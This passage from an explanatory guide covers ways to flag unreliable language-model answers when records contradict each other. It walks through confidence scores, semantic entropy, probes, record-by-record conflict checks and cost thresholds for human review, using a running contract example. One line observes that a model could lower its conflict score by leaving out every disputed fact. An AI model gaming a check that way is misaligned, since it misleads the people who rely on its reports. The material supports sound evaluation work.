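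To check the contract answer, a user could open a new chat, supply the same five records and ask how likely it is that "30 days" is correct, without saying that the answer came from a model. A low number would be a reason to look again, but a high one would be only weak reassurance, because the new chat would include the same two emails repeating "30 days" and lack the same page.

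## Flags from the model's own confidence

A flag is a mark on an answer that tells a person to check it. Asking the model how sure it is, as in the new chat about the contract, is the simplest way to produce one. Other methods use token probabilities, compare repeated answers or read the model's activations. Each method gives the answer a risk score, and answers that score above a cut-off get a flag. (A later section covers how to choose the cut-off.)

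### Five ways to score an answer

| Method | Input | Output | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities of the answer's tokens | An average over the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The question and the answer | A number or phrase | Text only | One short reply |
| Repeated sampling | The same context, several times | The share of answers that agree | Text only | Often 10 to 30 more answers |
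| Semantic entropy | The repeated answers | How widely their meanings vary | Text only | The same, plus comparisons between answers |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | An estimated chance that the answer is right | The model's internals | Almost none once trained |

To score an answer of T tokens by token probability, one usually averages the logarithms of their probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't look riskier just because it is long:

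risk = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_t

In a variant of stated confidence, the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True", so this variant needs token probabilities too.

A probe for errors works like the probes for conflict in the previous section, but it is trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The probe in Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, uses the activations from the prompt, so it can estimate the risk of an error before the model has written anything. Other probes use the activations at the last token of the answer. Running a probe takes very little compute, but for a contract archive, someone would first have to establish the right answers to many questions, including those on which the records disagree.

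### Ten answers in three groups

van Buuren's version of response entropy treated "30 days" and "thirty days" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further to catch what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. The procedure has four steps:

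1. Ask the model the same question several times, with sampling switched on.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, usually with another language model, and put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

Suppose a model gives these ten invented answers to the question about the contract file:

| Group | Answers | Share |
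|---|---|---|
| 30 days | "30 days"; "Thirty days"; "30 days' notice"; "It is 30 days"; "The period is thirty days"; "The company must give 30 days" | 0.6 |
| 60 days | "60 days"; "Sixty days"; "It is 60 days" | 0.3 |
| Depends | "30 or 60 days, depending on whether the parties signed" | 0.1 |

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

All ten wordings differ, so without grouping the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The comparison has to work in both directions because "30 days" arguably implies "30 or 60 days", but "30 or 60 days" doesn't imply "30 days". A one-way test might group them together and hide the only correct answer.

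An entropy of 0.90 would be a good reason to open the file, but it doesn't show which of the ten answers to trust, and a score for each answer could be misleading. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) state that such scores depend on the assumption that a correct answer is more similar to the model's other answers than an incorrect one is. They found support for this assumption across eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries, and propose using an answer's similarity to the others as its confidence score.

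If answers in the same group have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, each "30 days" answer matches five of the other nine and scores 0.56. Each "60 days" answer matches two and scores 0.22. The correct answer matches none and scores 0.

### How to judge a flag

AUROC works the same way for a risk score as for a confidence score, except that wrong answers should now score higher than right ones. It summarises the whole ranking in one number, but a user who accepts only the answers with the lowest risk cares most about one end of that ranking. A risk-coverage curve shows this by plotting two quantities as the user accepts more answers:

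coverage = accepted answers / all answers

error rate = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Suppose two flagging methods each rank ten answers, six right (R) and four wrong (W), from lowest to highest risk. Method A gives R R R W W R R R W W and method B gives W R R R R R R W W W. Both methods give the wrong answer the higher risk in 18 of the 24 possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

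| Answers accepted | Error rate with A | Error rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 of 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 of 10 | 29% | 14% |
| 8 of 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 40% | 40% |

Someone who can't tolerate errors could accept three answers with method A. With method B, the error rate never falls below 14%, because the answer with the lowest risk score is wrong.

Phillips and colleagues found a similar lower limit on the error rate in real data. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based scores could bring the error rate below 15% unless the system answered almost no questions. Adding the probe's score lowered the minimum error rate.

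A better confidence score can let users accept many more answers when they tolerate few errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two such scores, a model's check of its own answers and the average token probability. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the error rate among the highest-scoring 80% of answers was 36.9% with token probability and 27.1% with the model's own check. If users allowed errors in at most 10% of the answers they accepted, the share they could accept rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

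On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the check reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them reduced it to 37.5%. A team that relies on someone else's benchmark could therefore choose the wrong method for its own records.

### Comparisons with a passage in the context

Most comparisons of these methods ask models for facts from memory. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, also supplied passages, which is closer to work with records. They used two question sets, CoQA and TriviaQA, and tested whether each score could identify the model's errors. They then replaced the passages with wrong ones and tested whether the scores could tell the two conditions apart. These are the AUROC values for Gemma-2-9B:

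| Score | Errors, CoQA | Errors, TriviaQA | Wrong passage, CoQA | Wrong passage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.739 | 0.568 |
| Semantic entropy, 16 answers | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| Five trained variants, averaged | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.683 |
| Five trained variants, lowest probability | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

Semantic entropy needed 16 extra answers, yet it was worse at finding errors than a score from a single token. By contrast, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently beat token-level measures in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. One likely reason for the difference is that semantic entropy was exactly zero on most of the prompts in the newer study, and no cut-off can separate answers that have the same score.

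The last two rows use five copies of the model, each with slightly different extra training. Averaging their probabilities can hide a disagreement, so Manchingal and colleagues keep the lowest and highest probability that the copies give each answer. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible.

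Suppose the five copies give "30 days" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the last copy gives "60 days" a probability of 0.55. Since 0.40 is below 0.55, the system would return both figures, which is more useful here than a single answer with a confidence score. On CoQA, replacing the passages cut the share of questions on which the system committed to an answer from 47.6% to 3.6%.

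The method is not clearly best for every model. With Qwen2.5-7B, another measure of disagreement between the same copies was better at spotting wrong passages. The method also requires training on the type of question in the test, which semantic entropy does not. A wrong passage is also a different fault from a contradiction. If all five copies tend to give the figure that appears most often, they could all give 30 days.

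No method was best in every comparison without passages either. On TriviaQA questions answered from memory, Phillips and colleagues found semantic entropy better than their probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 against 0.750). The probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma 3 4B. The scores were only moderately correlated, and combining them generally gave the best results. The clearest exception was on the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system meet its target error rate.

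### When the model repeats the same mistake

Repeated answers can reveal an error only if they vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested several methods on these errors and, separately, on errors that varied. The table shows AUROC, averaged over their results for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets:

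| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's judgement that its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best methods to slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from its definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible, while some right answers vary and so get higher scores, which mark them as riskier.

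Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the questions were about facts the models had learned in training. With the contract file, both models would read the same two emails, so they would be more likely to make the same mistake.

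Misleading text can cause this kind of error. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write false but plausible passages, then asked three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each question 15 times. With a false passage, the share of correct answers was often close to zero. On questions the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, the false passage led them to answer incorrectly while their token-level uncertainty stayed low. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election and named him as president, with higher token scores than its earlier answer had.

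Zhou and colleagues also found that probes beat token probability, by a wide margin on TruthfulQA (0.794 against 0.591 for Qwen2.5-7B) and a small one on TriviaQA (0.812 against 0.774). They ran that comparison without passages, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch errors caused by a misleading record.

When repetition in the records leads a model to answer "30 days" every time, neither sampling agreement nor semantic entropy raises a flag, as with the biased answers in van Buuren's experiment. Asking 100 times instead of ten wouldn't help. A probe trained to detect conflict in the context, like the one Yang and colleagues built, might do better here than one trained to detect wrong answers, because it wouldn't depend on the model being unsure.

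### Changing the records instead of asking again

Another approach is to vary something that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. The simplest test is to reverse the order of the records. It requires only one extra answer, and it would have caught the contradictory answers about exercise and cholesterol in Han and colleagues' study. It won't catch an answer that depends on repetition, because "30 days" still appears in three records when the contract file is reversed.

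Removing one record at a time shows which ones the answer depends on. Take two imaginary models, one that goes with the most frequent figure and one that goes with the most recent contract document:

| Records in the context | Model that follows frequency | Model that follows the latest contract document |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 30 days | 60 days |
| Without the 2023 contract | 30 days | 60 days |
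| Without the 2024 amendment | 30 days | 30 days |
| Without the first email | 30 days | 60 days |
| Without the second email | 30 days | 60 days |
| Without the invoice | 30 days | 60 days |

The test flags only the second model, whose answer changes when the amendment is removed. The first model's answer stays the same because three records give 30 days, and removing any one of them leaves two. The leave-one-out test is therefore weakest where copying has made one side of a contradiction look well supported.

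A simple fix is to show the model one record at a time instead. The contract and both emails give 30 days, the amendment gives 60 and the invoice gives no figure. This takes five extra answers, as the leave-one-out test does, and reveals the contradiction whichever figure the model gives when it sees all five records together. It would also flag a properly signed amendment, since the old contract still gives 30 days. It doesn't work for questions that need several records together, such as whether the company gave enough notice on a particular date.

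If removing a record changes the notice period in the answer from one figure to another, that is a warning sign. A change to "not stated" is expected if the removed record was the only one that gave the notice period.

*CAR* (2026) judges how useful a document is by comparing how consistent a model's repeated answers to a question are with and without it. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a risk, because a false document can also make answers more consistent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that varies the search queries, the retrieved documents and the model's reasoning, then measures how often the final answers agree. Unlike reordering, varying the queries may find an amendment that the first query missed.

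### Adding a neutral sentence

A third kind of change leaves the records alone and alters the text around the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, add a sentence on the same topic that gives no information about the answer. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they add that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career. They ask each question 30 times in its original form and 30 times with such sentences, then measure the distance between the two sets of answers. They call the result cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

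C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

A score near 1 means that the extra sentences made little difference. The table gives the average AUROC across 16 models, with rephrased questions and ordinary repetition for comparison:

| Task | Same question repeated | Question rephrased | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
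| School statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
| Long factual texts | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| Computer code | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |

C3 was best on all six tasks, though often only slightly better than plain repetition. Its advantage in calibration was larger, with an expected calibration error of 0.166 on the short factual questions, compared with 0.393 for repetition. Stated confidence was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

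On every task, rephrasing the question did worse than repeating it unchanged. Wu and colleagues attribute this to changes in meaning, which are easy to introduce by accident. For example, "How much notice must the company give?" and "How much notice must the company get?" differ by one word, but a contract can set a different notice period for each.

The averages also include models that C3 didn't help. On the statistics questions, C3 raised the AUROC of Mistral Medium 3 from 0.629 to 0.751 but lowered that of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.598 to 0.549.

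Each score requires 60 answers, plus a model to decide which of them mean the same thing. That may be practical for a user with one important question, but an archive of 1,000 contracts would need 60,000 answers for just one score per contract.

C3 has a further weakness with contradictory records. Its main version compares the two sets of answers and ignores variation within each set. If a model answers "30 days" half the time and "60 days" half the time, with or without the extra sentences, the sets match and C3 is close to 1, so it would be sensible to check sampling agreement as well. A model that always answers "30 days" would still pass both tests. Wu and colleagues found questions on which models were stable but consistently wrong, though they did not test collections of records.

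### Asking about related facts

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Any method based on agreement between attempts would have given these answers full confidence. Adding misleading context, such as other models agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced accuracy on these questions to 33.8%.

To predict which answers would hold up, they asked the model about related facts. For a question about who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, these might concern the same person's career. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines the results:

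score = share right on the main question × (product of the shares right on the m related questions)^(1/m)

If the model is always right on the main question, and right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time on three related ones, the score is 1 × (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or about 0.71.

Xu and colleagues then tested four models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, using only questions that each model had answered correctly every time. With one piece of misleading context from other models, accuracy was between 81% and 88% for the 35% of questions with the highest scores, and between 71% and 77% for the 35% with the lowest. The score therefore partly predicts which answers will change, but many high-scoring answers still changed.

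Asking the models to reconsider their answers also reduced errors and took fewer resources. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on low-scoring questions from 70.8% to 83.5%. Having a model reason before answering was less reliable, and it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the equivalent questions from 74.0% to 68.1%.

The score requires 30 answers to the main question and ten to each related one, or roughly 110 answers per fact with an average of about eight related questions. Someone also has to know the right answer to every question, so the score can't be used in this form on a new contract file. Xu and colleagues also designed the test for models that should hold on to what they had learned when the context is misleading, whereas a model that works with records is supposed to follow its context.

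Asking related questions may still be useful. After the model answers "30 days", a user could ask whether any record changes the notice period, what the new period is and whether both parties signed the change. If the model replies that an amendment sets 60 days and that it can't find the signatures, its first answer needs checking, even if it would give that answer every time.

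## Flags from checking the answer against the records

If a model answers "30 days" every time, its confidence raises no flag, although the amendment in the file still gives 60. Comparing the answer with each record works however sure the model is. This takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Compare every claim with every record.
3. Label each pair according to whether the record supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent on it.
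4. Combine the labels into a verdict on the claim.

A language model usually does the first three steps, and a fixed rule does the fourth. These are the labels for four possible answers about the notice period:

| Record | "30 days" | "60 days" | "90 days" | "30 or 60 days, depending on whether the parties signed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract, 2023 | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | Supports in part |
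| 2. Amendment, 2024 | Contradicts | Supports | Contradicts | Supports in part |
| 3. First email | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | Supports in part |
| 4. Second email | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | Supports in part |
| 5. Invoice | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The outcome depends heavily on the rule in step 4. Many checkers accept a claim if at least one record supports it. That rule rejects "90 days" but accepts both "30 days" and "60 days".

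Another rule flags a claim if some records support it and others contradict it. This catches "30 days" and "60 days" but misses "90 days", which no record supports. A checker needs both rules, so that a claim passes only if at least one record supports it and none contradicts it. The conditional answer is the only one of the four that passes.

### Two scores for one disagreement

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, turned the second rule into two scores for a whole answer:

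CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting records / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of [contradicting records / (supporting records + contradicting records)]

Lower is better for both CS-C and CS-R. If the answer is just "30 days", its CS-C is 1 and its CS-R is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25. "60 days" also has a CS-C of 1, but its CS-R is 0.75 because the contract and both emails contradict it.

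That difference isn't evidence that the parties left the amendment unsigned, since both email writers may have copied the old figure. If 20 more emails repeated it, the CS-R of "30 days" would fall to 1/24, or about 0.04, while its CS-C would stay at 1. Kurfalı and Östling found that repetition also makes models more likely to choose a statement, so the same copies can push a model towards an answer and then make its CS-R look better. CS-C is therefore the safer flag for a collection that may contain copies.

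The conditional answer scores 0 on both measures because Liu and colleagues count a record as supporting a claim even if the record supports only part of the claim. They chose this definition to reward answers that acknowledge a disagreement. In a test on 100 examples, a stricter definition made little difference to how well the method detected conflicts.

### How well models detect the conflicts

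To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from existing datasets. It has 2,293 cases, each with one claim and a set of documents, and 1,280 of them contain a conflict. Some conflicts come from false passages that researchers planted, and some from ambiguity, such as pages about different people with the same name. Others come from opposing opinions on real web pages, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design.

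The table gives each model's precision and recall in finding conflicts. The last column covers only the opinion questions.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms on web pages without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.0% | 90.1% | 13 of 79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.8% | 90.1% | 11 of 79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 23 of 79 |

These are good results for fairly small, cheap models, but precision will probably be lower on real records. In the datasets other than the opinion questions, a case without a conflict consists of one supporting document and two random documents from other questions, which are easy to recognize as irrelevant to the claim. Records in a contract archive resemble each other much more closely, so the false alarm rates of 14% to 29% on web pages may be a better guide.

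Liu and colleagues also examined 50 of Gemini's errors and concluded that in 28 the answer key was wrong or outdated. Another 11 involved an internally inconsistent document, such as an article that first suggests cats can read human emotions and then contradicts this. Contract amendments often have this form. For example, "the notice period of 30 days is replaced by 60 days" contains both figures, and a careless reader could label it as supporting either.

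### Disagreement is not the same as error

A flag can also be sent back to the model so it can try again. Liu and colleagues tested this on the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. Each model chose between two options with the help of ten search results. If the method found a conflict, the model received the details and answered again. For comparison, they also told the models to pay attention to the evidence but didn't give them the conflict details.

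| Model | Ordinary prompt | Evidence instruction | Conflict feedback | Flagged answers that were already right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 81.8% |

Feedback raised accuracy in all four models, by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points more than the instruction did. Of its flagged answers, Gemini corrected 37 of the 50 wrong ones and changed only 5 of the 171 right ones to wrong. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, since a second attempt helped models in the reconsideration test described earlier. Liu and colleagues did not test a second attempt without the conflict details.

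The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows that for three of the four models, flagged answers were right about as often as answers in general. A conflict flag shows that the sources disagree, which a reader should know, but on this test it was mostly useless for predicting which answers were wrong.

Feedback can also make an answer worse. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first chose the correct option, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It switched after the feedback because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing gum was also illegal.

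### The right response depends on the kind of conflict

A model that has found a disagreement still has to decide what to do about it. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Trained annotators sorted the questions into five types, each with its own appropriate response:

| Type | Questions | Example | Appropriate response |
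|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without unnecessary doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the most recent figure |
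| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the unreliable source |

The researchers then compared four kinds of prompt. The first was an ordinary request for an answer. In the second, which they call a pipeline, the model predicted the type of conflict in one step and answered in another. In the third, it gave the type and the answer together in a single step. In the fourth, it received the correct type from the annotators. These are the shares of appropriate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on:

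| Type | Ordinary prompt | Pipeline | Type and answer together | Told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |
| All | 68.3% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 89.3% |

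Nearly all of the pipeline's benefit came from conflicting opinions, where the share of appropriate responses doubled. With the ordinary prompt, the model often gave only one side or strongly favoured it. The high figures in the last column suggest that the model could usually write a suitable answer once it had the correct conflict type. Identifying the type was harder. In a separate test of five models, the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted it correctly for 65.3% of the questions.

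Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, including its own. Its grades matched people's on 89 of 100 examples, so the doubling is too large to be a grading error, but the smaller differences are less certain. The proportions of each type of conflict reflect how Cattan and colleagues chose the questions, so they don't show how often these conflicts arise in ordinary searches.

The contract file doesn't fit any of the five types, because whether the 30-day figure is outdated depends on the missing signatures. A model that must name a type before answering would have to guess whether the parties signed. The response for conflicting opinions, which describes both sides, comes closest to what the reader needs. Even with both signatures in the file, the old contract would still contradict "60 days", so a checker also needs the version information described earlier to avoid a false alarm.

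### What a citation proves

An accurate citation can still mislead, as in the earlier "30 days" example, because it covers only one cell of the table at the start of this section.

Cattan and colleagues told the models to cite search results for every sentence, then measured the share of factual sentences that the results supported. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, this share was 96.2% with the ordinary prompt, 96.1% with the pipeline and 96.8% when the prompt gave the correct type. Across the same three prompts, the share of appropriate responses rose from 68.3% to 89.3%, and a checker that looked only for support would have missed almost all of this improvement.

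In one example, a response says the fifth season of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017, then says it was released on 30 May 2017, citing a different source for each date. Each sentence accurately reports its source, but the second source was wrong because 30 May was the date of the final episode. The response presents both dates as true.

Citations still save time, because a reader who sees "30 days" can go straight to the clause in the 2023 contract. They would be more useful if they also listed the evidence against the claim, as in "30 days (records 1, 3 and 4; record 2 gives 60)". Checking each claim against each record produces this information.

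### About one unsupported claim in five gets past the best checkers

Support checkers answer the simpler question of whether a text backs up a claim. Some are small models with special training for this task, and others are general models that act as judges. Developers often compare them on a public benchmark described in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Each case has a claim, one or more documents and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. Since most claims in some of the datasets are supported, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which gives a checker 50% if it accepts everything:

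balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average was about 79.5% as of 15 November 2026. nimble-v4-max achieved that score. It is a 27-billion-parameter model that returns probabilities for set answers instead of writing text. Progress at the top seems slow, since *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model.

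Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, combines three commercial models and also reaches 79.5%. They compared it with each of the three on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Specialised model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Specialised model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
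| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The checkers have similar balanced accuracies but make different errors. If an answer had 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, the general-purpose model would flag about 26 claims, including 8 of the unsupported ones. Model A would flag about 16, including 7 of the unsupported ones.

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and do not identify the models inside it, so nobody else can rerun the test. But they released its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score. They also froze the system before the test and ran the full set once.

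Checkers look better in other tests. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each agreed with human labels about 91% of the time, for roughly two to three cents per question. That is ordinary accuracy, which can be higher than balanced accuracy when one label is more common. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FaithLens* that their 8-billion-parameter checker outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks. They used relabelled data, so their scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

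None of these figures measures how well a checker handles contradictory records. The leaderboard's label indicates only whether the documents support a claim, so a checker could judge support correctly every time and still approve "30 days".

### How a misleading answer can still pass

Errors can enter at the first step. Suppose the checker splits "30 or 60 days, depending on whether the parties signed" into "the notice period is 30 days" and "the notice period is 60 days". Each claim contradicts some of the records, so the only correct answer gets a CS-C of 1, the worst possible score.

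This may have affected another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which three models wrote reports from web pages that disagree. CS-C was between 0.51 and 0.54 with no instruction about disagreement, and between 0.50 and 0.56 with detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts. The models may have ignored the instructions, but Liu and colleagues suspect that a balanced passage, in which one source reports X and another reports Y, sometimes became two claims that each counted as a conflict.

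Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide errors. In the merged sentence from the section on summaries, the parties amended the contract and "later confirmed" 30 days. This could be split into one claim about an amendment and another about later emails that quote 30 days. The file supports both claims, so checking them separately would miss the false link between them.

Checking a long text as a single claim isn't a good alternative. On full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore caught 33. Of 15 examined cases that only GauntletScore got right, Hobbs and Hinson attribute eight to reading the summary one sentence at a time. AI agents did this analysis and no person checked it, but the explanation is plausible because one wrong detail is easy to overlook in an otherwise accurate summary.

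Comparing claims with one record at a time causes a different problem, because some claims can only be checked against several records together. For example, checking whether the company gave enough notice on a certain date requires both the contract and the termination letter. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that a judge that reads the whole context at once may miss subtle contradictions, while one that reads it piece by piece may miss evidence from elsewhere. Checking each record separately and then checking together those that seem relevant would cover more cases than either check alone.

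A checker can't compare a claim with a record it never receives. If the search misses the amendment, "30 days" passes every rule above and the sufficiency check described earlier. ConflictBench and the leaderboard both supply the documents, so their results don't include search failures. One precaution is to search again for evidence against the claim, for example with "change to the notice period". The researchers who collected the opinion questions in ConflictBench similarly searched Google with both positive and negative versions of each question.

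Copied records are hard to handle because a checker has to recognize them as copies. GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once. But each benchmark claim came with its own text as the only evidence, so the leaderboard result barely tests that rule.

Sources also differ in quality, but Liu and colleagues weight them equally. When they had a model judge each document's trustworthiness first, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* reports that fact-checking models that use retrieved text become less reliable when sources of different credibility disagree.

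### Omissions leave nothing to check

If a summary of the contract file never mentions notice, it contains no claim that the amendment could contradict. Its CS-C can then be 0 even though the reader learns nothing about the dispute. A model could improve its score by leaving out every disputed fact.

Comparing the records with each other avoids this, because it doesn't depend on what the answer includes. Five records make ten pairs, and in the contract file three of those pairs disagree on notice: the amendment against the contract and against each email. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, built a system that does this before the model answers. A small classifier examines each pair, and a language model (GPT-4o mini) checks the pairs on which the classifier is unsure. The table shows the results for 5,000 pairs:

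| Method | Accuracy | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier only | 89.2% | $0 |
| Classifier, then language model if unsure | 90.8% | $12.80 |
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | $34.00 |

The evidence for ConflictRAG is fairly weak. GPT-4o planted the test's contradictions, and people who checked 100 examples found that 91% were planted correctly. The gap between 89.2% and 90.8% is therefore too small to mean much. When Wang and colleagues used the detector on naturally ambiguous questions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 88.7% to 83.4%. The two-stage design costs less, which they present as an advantage, but the saving is trivial for a single contract file because checking all ten pairs with the language model cost only about seven cents. That check was also more accurate.

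Cost matters more for large collections. Checking an answer with 20 claims against 300 records takes 20 × 300 = 6,000 comparisons, and comparing all the records with each other takes 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850. In 2024, LLM-AggreFact warned that checking an answer with GPT-4 could cost more than ten times as much as writing it. Prices have changed since then, but the number of comparisons still grows in the same way as the collection gets larger.

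Giving the model all the records at once is cheaper, but Liu and colleagues warn that it often reduces accuracy, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts. Liu and colleagues also suggest checking only the most important claims. If the company only needs to know how much notice to give, there is one claim to check against five records.

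## Thresholds, abstention and human review

Checking one answer against five records takes a few minutes. A company with 1,000 contract files can't do that for every answer, so it needs a rule for which answers to accept, send to a reviewer or withhold. The best rule depends on how much reviews and errors cost.

Suppose a review costs 2 and an error that nobody catches costs 20, and suppose for now that a review catches every error. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong:

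expected cost of accepting = 20 × p

cost of reviewing = 2

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 20 and a review carries a loss of 2, review is the better choice when p, the chance of error, is above 10%. Accepting an answer with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the loss from a review. At a 30% chance of error, the expected loss is 6, three times the loss from a review.

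The cut-off for human review depends on how the answer will be used. If a review costs 2 units, it isn't worthwhile for a rough count of contracts, where an error might cost only 1. If the company is about to send a termination letter, an error might cost 200, so a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%.

If no reviewer is available, the system can abstain, but then the user has to look up the notice period or do without it. If the loss from that is 5, abstaining is better only when the chance of error is above 25%.

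### Turning a score into a chance of error

These rules work only if p is roughly right, and a stated confidence of 95% often doesn't mean a 5% chance of error. Recalibration replaces the stated figure with a measured one. The company draws a random sample from its own archive, has people establish the right answers, and counts the errors at each level of confidence. This sample of 200 is invented:

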